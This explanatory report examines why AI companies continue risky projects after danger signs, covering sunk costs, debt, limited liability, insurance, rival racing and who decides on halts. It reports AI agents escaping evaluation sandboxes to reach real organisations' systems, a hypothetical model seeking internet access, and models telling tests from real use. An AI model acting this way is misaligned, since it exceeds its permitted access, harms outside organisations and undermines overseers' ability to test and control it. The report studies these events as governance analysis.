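# Why AI companies continue risky projects after danger signs: sunk costs, disclosure and corporate governance

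## The decision to stop or disclose, and who makes it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data and can write, do research or operate a computer with little supervision. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, though each law that regulates them sets its own threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing as they have since 2020, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

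These companies also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided. A bad test result, alarming behaviour in use or a worried memo from an engineer is a danger sign if it gives the firm reason to think the system may cause serious harm. The firm can then call a halt, which means it stops training the system, using it internally or releasing it, either temporarily or permanently. It can also add safeguards and carry on, or do nothing. Some developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which abilities or risks require which safeguards, or a halt. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The rules still leave a lot to judgement, so it matters who makes the decision.

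### One case from start to finish

Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier developer, has spent $700 million on training a new model and needs another $100 million to finish. It also owes a data-centre company $2 billion over the next three years. The $700 million is a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that no later decision can recover. The $2 billion is a committed cost, which Larkfield has not yet paid but owes whether or not the project continues. Stopping today would therefore save only the $100 million, though Larkfield could use the data centre for other work.

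Real commitments are much larger. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. This upper estimate may include capacity that Anthropic could still cancel.

A Larkfield tester reads the logs of 200 runs in which the model was repairing software inside a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the outside world. In four runs the model looked for a route to the internet, and in one it succeeded. She has to decide whether this is a fault in the test set-up or something to report. A false alarm would take up a day of her colleagues' time and lose her some credibility, but if she doesn't report it, probably nobody will ever know.

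Real warning signs can be less clear than hers. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in May 2026 OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. That same month, agents under evaluation had left their sandbox and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

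OpenAI has since made pausing the default at this stage. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a similar rule, Larkfield's tester would not have to persuade anyone that a pause was needed.

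Next, staff with more authority judge the result. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, does this. Under the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group receives a report on the tests and can either decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper testing. It then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice.

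Under Amazon's framework, by contrast, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), any result above the threshold goes to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then decides whether to proceed. So the senior vice-president who receives the warning runs the team whose work would stop. The paper scored Amazon at 10% on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management about risk.

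Advisers who cannot stop a project may be right about its dangers and still fail to prevent harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from disasters in other fields, discusses the space shuttle Challenger. A few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Larkfield's safety staff also have to protect their standing, because managers soon stop inviting a team to meetings if it asks for a halt every month.

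The chief executive must now decide whether to order the halt. It would delay the launch by perhaps two months, send some customers to a rival and worry investors just before a funding round. She would have to answer for all of that by the next quarter. Continuing risks a break-in that may never happen. If it does happen, much of the damage will fall on a hospital or a bank that never dealt with Larkfield. This is external harm, which falls on people outside the firm and which the firm does not pay for. Bengio and colleagues count it among the market failures that may leave AI companies with too little reason to reduce risk. The executive could lose her job and the company in a disaster, but the loss from a needless halt is nearly certain, and she would be held responsible for it.

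Larkfield's board meets in six weeks. What it learns depends largely on what the executive reports, and the executive could reduce the matter to "containment issue, resolved". If the model later causes harm, a director who knew of the four runs and did nothing will be more exposed, at least to press criticism, than one who was never told. OpenAI has a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, to oversee these decisions, but it still depends on someone reporting the problem to it.

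Bad news can also fail to reach the top of a company. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. Kroll and colleagues write that the department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that caused it to fail.

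The chief executive and her lawyers usually decide whether to tell outsiders. Disclosure could drive away Larkfield's customers, keep it from a higher valuation or lead to a lawsuit, while silence does it no harm unless the story gets out. Outsiders can't easily find out for themselves, because developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems in development and their models' results on internal tests. Laws in a few places now require companies to report some incidents, which removes part of the choice.

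Finally, the same executive decides whether to resume the work or end it. She now has two months of delay to explain, and ending the project would be worse for her because she would have to tell investors that the $700 million is gone. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would give the decision to resume a written basis, but it doesn't settle who checks the document. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable, and Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find a laboratory that had said who outside the company can stop anything.

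### Research, release and telling others

Deciding whether to stop involves at least three separate choices for Larkfield: whether to continue the research, whether to release the product, and whether to tell anyone.

OpenAI has separate rules for developing a model and releasing it. A model that reaches a "High" level of ability needs security controls during development and further safeguards before release, but work on it can continue. At the "Critical" level, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for development to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Between research and release, employees use the model for their own work, a stage that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from each stage to the next, and says that the company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time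 to meet its safety standards.

Delaying a product's release protects the public only from dangers that begin with release. The agents that reached Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations. When a firm delays a launch, investors and regulators should therefore ask whether it has also stopped training and internal use. Often it has stopped them only in part or not at all. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

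Whether to tell others is a separate decision from whether to stop the work. Larkfield could stop for two months and call it a change of schedule, or it could publish the four runs, add a monitor and keep training. A firm that both stops and discloses may still announce a decision weeks after acting on it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that it announced the resumption on 23 October.

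A promise to disclose may also depend on whether the model is released. OpenAI promised in its framework to publish test results for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary. That promise would seem not to cover a model that the company abandons before deployment, however alarming its results.

Stopping and disclosing protect people in different ways. A halt deals only with the system the firm controls, so it does not reveal similar faults in other developers' systems. Disclosure lets a victim repair its systems and lets other developers look for the same fault in their own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

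### When carrying on is the right decision

Danger signs can be false alarms, and if real danger is rare, most of them may be. Suppose one new model in twenty is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so about two alarms in three are false. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

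Ignoring the alarm is still unsafe. A one-in-three chance that a model is dangerous is very high, and a short halt for a better test may be a small loss compared with the harm the model could do. But a firm that investigates a danger sign properly and then carries on may have decided well. It should be judged on what it knew and checked at the time, because the outcome also depends on luck.

Tests can also miss dangerous abilities before release because, Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A clean result is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Larkfield's chief executive faces much the same dilemma but has less time to decide.

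Halting a project also has drawbacks. Users wait longer for a product that might have helped them, including those who would have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Safety research can stall too, because researchers need to run the model to study it. When OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, much of the work on its then unreleased model Astra stayed paused until teams could move it into more secure systems. OpenAI said it gave priority to moving safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended), which means that this work had to be moved as well.

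The financial cost is harder to determine. OpenAI spoke of "great cost" without giving a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small compared with the cost of training a model, but it excludes the lost time, which worries executives most.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Four kinds of evidence bear on why firms continue after danger signs, and none of them settles the matter alone.

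Economic models derive a firm's behavior from stated assumptions. A model can show, for instance, that a firm that pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes will accept risks it would refuse if it paid for all of it. Finding out whether real executives reason this way, and what fraction of the harm they expect to pay for, requires other evidence.

Laboratory experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers can give two groups the same failing project, tell only one of them that a lot of money has already been spent on it, and compare their decisions. If the groups are assigned at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to that information. But volunteers with an imaginary budget have no board or rivals, and their careers don't depend on what they decide. Experiments on teams can still usefully test popular remedies. Kroll and colleagues cite research that found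 that appointing someone to argue against the group had limited effect when the dissent was not sincere.

Studies of firms in other industries examine decisions with real stakes. Investigators of a disaster can often read the memos and trace where a warning stopped, which no experiment can do. Kroll and colleagues conclude from such cases that people commonly knew of the hazards beforehand and failed to act. This is a convincing account of how warnings get lost, but a much weaker guide to how often firms ignore them, because inquiries usually follow disasters and rarely examine companies that heeded a warning or ignored one without consequences. Statistical studies of many firms avoid some of this bias, though they mostly concern familiar products and harms that a company can survive.

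The AI cases of 2026 are the closest match but the least well documented. There are few of them, they are recent, and most of the detail comes from the companies or their opponents. California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety and that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research, the outside evaluators who had found several of them, said publicly that they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

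Even a public halt may be hard to interpret. Anthropic delayed the start of training on new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that claim. Halts that firms never disclosed are missing from the record, so a count of known halts will omit some of the most cautious decisions as well as some of the most secretive.

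## Working out what a firm gains and loses by stopping

An owner deciding whether to halt a project has two amounts to compare. Continuing brings the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, less the part of any harm that the firm itself would pay for. Halting leaves the owner with whatever the firm is then worth. The owner gains by continuing when

V − sH > A

where V is the expected value of continuing, H is the expected harm, s is the share of that harm the firm would pay for, and A is the value left after a halt. A can be larger than it looks, because it includes unspent cash, computers that can do other work and the chance to resume later with a better test. It shrinks if customers leave for a rival in the meantime.

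### Why past spending drops out

Suppose Larkfield's owners have spent $700 million on a model and need another $100 million to finish it. They once expected the finished model to be worth $500 million to them, but after the danger sign they allow for lawsuits and lost customers and expect $80 million. Finishing would therefore lose them $20 million. Counted from the start of the project, they would be down $720 million if they finished and $700 million if they stopped, which is the same $20 million difference. That difference would not change if they had already spent $7 billion.

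Past spending matters only through what it bought. Larkfield's model is nearly done, so finishing it costs $100 million rather than $800 million. That progress can favour continuing. Before the danger sign, it made sense to spend the last $100 million on a model worth $500 million, even though the project as a whole would lose $300 million.

Larkfield owes $2 billion for its data centre whether it stops or continues, so this debt also cancels out of the comparison. A director who hears that the contract makes a halt impossible should ask which payments would fall due only if the firm stopped. Larkfield has no such payments. But this reasoning assumes that the firm can pay its debts, and the answer can change completely if it can't.

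### How debt makes a bad bet attractive

Suppose a firm has assets of 60 million and a project that would use them all. The project yields 160 million with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so continuing is worth 0.3 × 160 = 48 million. If the firm has no debts, its owners stop and keep the 60 million.

Now suppose the firm owes 100. If it stops, its creditors take the 60 and the owners get nothing. If it continues and succeeds, it repays the 100 and the owners keep 60. The owners' expected gain from continuing is therefore 0.3 × 60 = 18, so they continue, even though this cuts the creditors' expected repayment from 60 to 30.

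Owners can prefer to continue even when stopping wouldn't bankrupt the firm. With debts of 50, the firm could stop, pay everyone in full and leave its owners with 10, but continuing would be worth 0.3 × 110 = 33 to them. In this example, the owners prefer the gamble once the debt passes about 17. It is therefore not enough for a director or lender to ask whether the firm can afford to halt. Committed costs reliably stop affecting the owners' choice only if the firm could still pay them after the project had failed. If the firm that owes 100 had another 100 in cash outside the project, its owners would again compare 60 with 48 and stop.

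Economists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the underlying conflict between owners and lenders in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The standard example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open and some of them made ever riskier loans with government-insured deposits. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

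Some firms in financial trouble don't gamble, however. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje used a natural experiment that changed firms' debt levels for reasons outside their control. He found that firms approaching financial distress chose less risky investments, especially if they had bank loans or debts due soon. Lenders who can monitor a borrower and demand repayment may prevent it from gambling, so it matters who an AI company's creditors are and what they want.

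### Harm that the owners do not pay for

Even a firm with no debt can have reason to continue a project when the expected harm to others exceeds the firm's own expected gain. Suppose the same project now succeeds with probability 0.9, but failure destroys the firm and does 1,000 of harm to other people. Owners who can lose only the firm will continue, because continuing is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to them and stopping is worth 60. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would subtract an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which would reduce the value of continuing to 44, and they would stop.

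Company law gives most owners limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm. In this example, they would continue until the chance of disaster reached 62.5%, while owners liable for all the harm would stop at about 8.6%. A fine or lawsuit that recovered half the harm wouldn't persuade shareholders to stop. They would have to expect to pay more than 84% of it.

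Limited liability also reduces what a firm will spend to find out whether a danger sign is real. Suppose a perfect test could tell this firm in advance whether the project would fail. The firm could then continue nine times out of ten and stop the tenth time, which is worth 150 before paying for the test. Without the test, owners who bore all the harm would stop and keep 60, so they would pay up to 90 for it. Owners who could lose only the firm would continue without the test and expect 144, so they would pay at most 6. They might decline a test that cost far less than the harm it could prevent.

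Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it does not have enough assets to pay for the harm it may do. Shavell showed that such parties take too little care, engage in dangerous activities too often and have less reason to buy liability insurance, since it would partly cover losses they would never have to pay. The problem is milder where the law holds people liable only for carelessness, because they can then avoid liability entirely by taking proper care.

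Evidence suggests that firms respond to these limits. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) examines a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' environmental clean-up costs. After the ruling, the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to other subsidiaries, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution controls. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) estimates that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. A regulator should therefore check which legal entity in an AI company's group would owe the damages, and what that entity owns.

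A rich developer has more to lose. If the firm in the example had enough other assets to cover the full 1,000, and the victims could claim them, its owners would stop. But a high market value doesn't guarantee that a company could pay victims, because much of that value may vanish in the disaster that creates the claims.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts are unusually open to inspection because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company must file a registration statement with US regulators before such a sale, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank in that version, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and got very different totals.

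Reuters had already reported at least $518 billion in commitments from an earlier confidential draft, in an article CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That figure adds up the amounts for six suppliers, including up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Fortune counted $542 billion to $567 billion by including Google chips that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The New York Times counted $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributed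 the same figure to MarketWatch and cautioned that it mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total in an amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure," with payments running to 2045. The total includes contracts signed after 30 September but excludes the reserved Google chips, which could add $125 billion to $150 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the total had risen to $900.9 billion by 10 November.

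The $895.4 billion total is the best single figure for what Anthropic has signed for, but it overstates what Anthropic must pay. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that about $213.8 billion of it depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, buildings or regulatory approval. The remaining $680 billion or so appears to be firm.

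The terms differ greatly between suppliers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Two smaller suppliers look less certain. The analyst Nick Patience noted that Lambda had missed a lease deadline and Nscale had not yet found financing. Nscale also warns in its prospectus, described in tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*, that Anthropic may be able to drop any part of the project that arrives late.

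| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic could get out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Google; must pay any shortfall | Sean; Infobae |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn, to April 2036 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon; must pay any shortfall | Sean |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn, to June 2033 | For a breach, or for any part Microsoft fails to deliver | Sean |
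| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161bn | Only in a default | CNA; Infobae |
| SpaceX (xAI's parent) | Up to $120.5bn, to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from March | Infobae; UA.News |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | May drop parts that arrive late | tradingcenter.it |
| Lambda | $34.9bn or $41.3bn, depending on the report | May terminate after the missed deadline | Patience; Infobae |

A shortfall clause makes a spending commitment hard to escape. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum, it pays Amazon the difference. If it used only $70 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the other $40 billion.

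Anthropic's sunk costs are much smaller. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anyone who says Anthropic has "already spent" hundreds of billions is confusing money it has promised with money it has lost.

Anthropic could halt for a few months without coming close to bankruptcy, so its financial commitments are irrelevant to that decision. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its November share sale brought in about $79.4 billion for the company, and a private sale to business partners added $26 billion. That makes roughly $237 billion, against $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027.

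These commitments matter much more in a decision to stop for good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. If that includes the first year's payments, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion, annualized. If Anthropic had no revenue and cancelled no contracts, its money would run out around early 2029, even if it paid no salaries. Anthropic needs to keep growing to meet its commitments, and the further it falls behind, the more its owners resemble those of the firm owing 100.

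The cost of stopping also depends on whether the firm halts training or withdraws a model already in use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. At the same time, the company could not meet all its customers' demand, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If it stopped training a model, it could use some of the idle capacity to serve customers and buy less at short notice. Its computing contracts therefore give it little reason to keep training a suspect model. Withdrawing a model that customers already use would cost much more, because customers can leave at any time while Anthropic must still pay its computing bills (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook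 for billions in compute*, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's financing also penalises lost revenue. Anthropic can pay part of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion in notes, loans that can turn into shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement. On the full amount, that would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Before approving such a deal, a director could ask for an exception for revenue lost to a safety halt.

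Anthropic's suppliers would bear much of the loss if it failed. Broadcom has guaranteed part of one $63 billion leasing deal and could lose up to about $43 billion. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Its promise to pay helps other companies finance the construction. The banks in Gilje's study wanted borrowers to be cautious. Suppliers also want to be repaid, but they profit when Anthropic uses more computing, so they may be less inclined to urge a halt.

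After Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" in pacing its training and releases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that the listing had strengthened the company's finances. This makes his promise more credible for now, since a company that would still have cash after a failed project is less tempted to gamble. The promise will be less credible if Anthropic uses the new money to take on more commitments.

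OpenAI's position is harder to judge. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that total doesn't show how much the company could cancel. CNA puts Stargate, OpenAI's best-known data-centre project, at $500 billion, and OpenAI expects to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, so outsiders cannot yet compare its contracts with its cash, as they can for Anthropic.

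### Whether financial pressure leads to harm

These examples assume that owners calculate coolly. Studies of ordinary companies suggest that money does affect safety, whether or not anyone does the sums.

Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017) that firms with more debt, and firms closer to bankruptcy, had more product recalls and more serious ones. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because a firm that hides its faults will look safer than one that reports them. If indebted firms are also more tempted to hide faults, the study may understate the link between debt and product failures.

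*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, found higher injury rates at firms with more debt. Bad managers may both borrow too much and neglect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined sudden changes in firms' cash. Injuries rose after a loss of cash and fell after a gain, which makes it more likely that the shortage of money was itself a cause. Firms with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so saving on safety seems to have lost even the owners money, though they may have had no cheaper way to raise cash.

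A profitable company can come under pressure too. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that firms that only just met or beat stock-market analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates roughly 5% to 15% higher than firms that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. These firms had also given employees heavier workloads and cut spending that managers could easily postpone. A rush of orders, which could raise both profits and injuries, wouldn't explain the spending cuts.

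Anthropic now has analysts' forecasts to meet, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter before it listed. The pattern that Caskey and Ozel found gives its directors a reason to examine closely any safety work that managers postpone near the end of a quarter. They can't use it to estimate how likely an AI disaster is. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, and the employer usually pays for part of the harm. A firm has less chance to learn from a rare disaster that mostly harms people outside it, and less reason to pay for prevention. Financial pressure could well have a larger effect on the risk of such a disaster, but no study of recalls or injuries can measure that effect.

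### What the Ford Pinto memo really compared

The Ford Pinto is the best-known example of a company weighing lives against money, but the story is usually told wrongly. The Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In the familiar version, Ford left the tank alone because it calculated that repairs would cost $137 million, while lawsuits over deaths and injuries would cost only $49.5 million.

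Both figures come from an analysis that two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, prepared in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. As Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the analysis dealt with leaks when vehicles rolled over, not with rear collisions, and covered cars from every manufacturer on the American market. Grush and Saunby estimated the cost of preventing the leaks at about $137 million, or $11 a vehicle for 12.5 million cars and light trucks. They estimated the benefit at $49.5 million, counting 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each.

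The $200,000 was based on the regulator's own estimate of what a death cost society, not on what Ford would pay in court, which could be far more. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over a single Pinto crash, though the judge cut this to $3.5 million.

In terms of the owner's comparison, Grush and Saunby set s at 1, because they counted all the harm, whoever would pay for it. The memo is therefore poor evidence that Ford ignored harm to others, though it doesn't excuse the design of the Pinto's tank. Its conclusion depended on valuing each death at $200,000. At about $690,000, the safety measure would have broken even. Someone reviewing an AI developer's case for continuing should check whether the developer has valued the harm too low, since that can lead to the wrong answer even when the firm counts every victim.

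### Making the owners pay

If owners take excessive risks because other people bear the losses, the natural remedy is to make the owners pay for those losses. Lawmakers could make developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if no one proves carelessness. They could also require developers to hold enough assets to cover a large claim, or to buy insurance. In the example with 1,000 of harm, a fair insurance premium would be 100, because the insurer would have a one-in-ten chance of paying the full amount. Continuing would then be worth 44 to the owners, and they would stop. With only 60 in assets, though, the firm might be unable to pay the premium.

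The strongest evidence I would point to for compulsory cover is outside AI.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a rule that required Texas oil and gas producers to insure against clean-up costs they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. He found that small producers' environmental records improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Caskey and Ozel similarly found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker where a firm's insurance premiums responded more to its workers' claims.

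Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for using insurance to regulate frontier AI. An insurer can charge risky clients more, inspect them, and refuse cover until they adopt certain precautions. It can also pay for safety research that helps all its clients. Trout expects the most benefit for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Customers can punish a firm by buying elsewhere if its product injures them, but a hospital that never dealt with the firm cannot. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

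Insurance can also make matters worse, because a firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout describes insurers that underpriced risks to win business, and others that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. The insurer must also learn about the danger sign to price the risk correctly. If it believed that the example firm had a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%, it would charge about 10, and the owners would continue with an expected 134. Low limits on cover have a similar effect, since a policy for 300 would cost about 30 and continuing would be worth 114, still far more than 60.

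Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine risks. He would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its clients own together. He would bar a developer from relying on a captive, an insurer it sets up to cover only itself. Members of a mutual would have reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. But as competitors, they might be reluctant to show each other their worst test results.

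Probably no one could price such a policy well, because insurers usually rely on past claims and frontier AI has produced no catastrophe on which to base an estimate. Governments and insurers have arranged cover for rare nuclear disasters, but that cover has limits. American reactor operators share large losses through a pool of roughly $16 billion, and federal law caps their liability at about that level. Existing AI cover seems much smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower.

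In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the problem that developers may not have enough assets to pay for a catastrophe. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers paid for the risk while they still had money. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, for instance, a court could consider how much worse the attack might have been. But judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen, and developers would have another reason not to disclose near misses.

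Liability can also stop projects that are worth continuing. Even a developer that pays for all the harm its model does won't collect all the benefit, because users often gain more than they pay. In the example, owners who bear the full harm stop, because continuing is worth 44 to them and stopping is worth 60. If success also brought outsiders a benefit of more than about 18, society would be better off if the firm continued. A legislature could respond by limiting full liability to the gravest harms, those that no plausible benefit to users would outweigh.

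For the worst outcomes, neither remedy can work through compensation, because nobody could pay for the deaths of millions of people and the courts might not survive to order payment. A regulator that takes such outcomes seriously has to require precautions or a halt in advance, rather than rely on the firm's fear of having to pay damages.

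## Allowing for what rivals will do

A firm that would stop a risky project if it had the market to itself may continue because it has competitors. If it stops and a rival doesn't, it loses customers to the rival and can still suffer from a disaster the rival causes.

Suppose Larkfield has one competitor, Denholm. If both firms race to build the next model, or both stop, each is worth 100. If only one stops, it is worth 40 and the other 160. A disaster destroys both firms. The table shows Larkfield's value multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster, for two sets of risks.

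| Larkfield | Denholm | Value without a disaster | Lower risks | Higher risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 100 | 10% risk: 90 | 70% risk: 30 |
| Stops | Races | 40 | 8% risk: 36.8 | 20% risk: 32 |
| Races | Stops | 160 | 8% risk: 147.2 | 20% risk: 128 |
| Stops | Stops | 100 | 2% risk: 98 | 2% risk: 98 |

At the lower risks, Larkfield does better by racing whatever Denholm does. If Denholm races, Larkfield gets 90 by racing and 36.8 by stopping. If Denholm stops, Larkfield gets 147.2 by racing and 98 by stopping. Denholm faces the same payoffs, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 90 each, although each would get 98 if both stopped.

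Stopping alone is a bad choice for Larkfield because it reduces the risk only from 10% to 8%. Larkfield would accept a loss of about 2 in the value of its business for that reduction, but stopping alone would reduce the value by 60.

At the higher risks, a firm that expects its rival to race has a reason to stop, because stopping alone is worth 32 and racing together is worth 30. But if Larkfield expects Denholm to stop, it still prefers to race, which is worth 128 rather than 98. Each firm therefore wants the other to stop, and may keep racing despite the greater danger in the hope that it will. If neither can tell what the other will do, the only stable pattern is for each to race about 94% of the time, which leaves a 64% chance of disaster.

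At the lower risks, the two firms together are worth 180 if both race, 184 if one stops and 196 if both stop. An investor with equal stakes in both would therefore gain even if only Larkfield stopped, though Larkfield's other shareholders would strongly oppose that.

With these payoffs, a firm stops alone only if the danger is very high. Even if Larkfield's halt removed all the risk, Larkfield would stop only if the risk with both firms racing exceeded 60%. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. At 25%, racing together would still be worth 75 to Larkfield. But a lesser disaster could also ruin a company, so the risk to the company should be higher than the risk to humanity.

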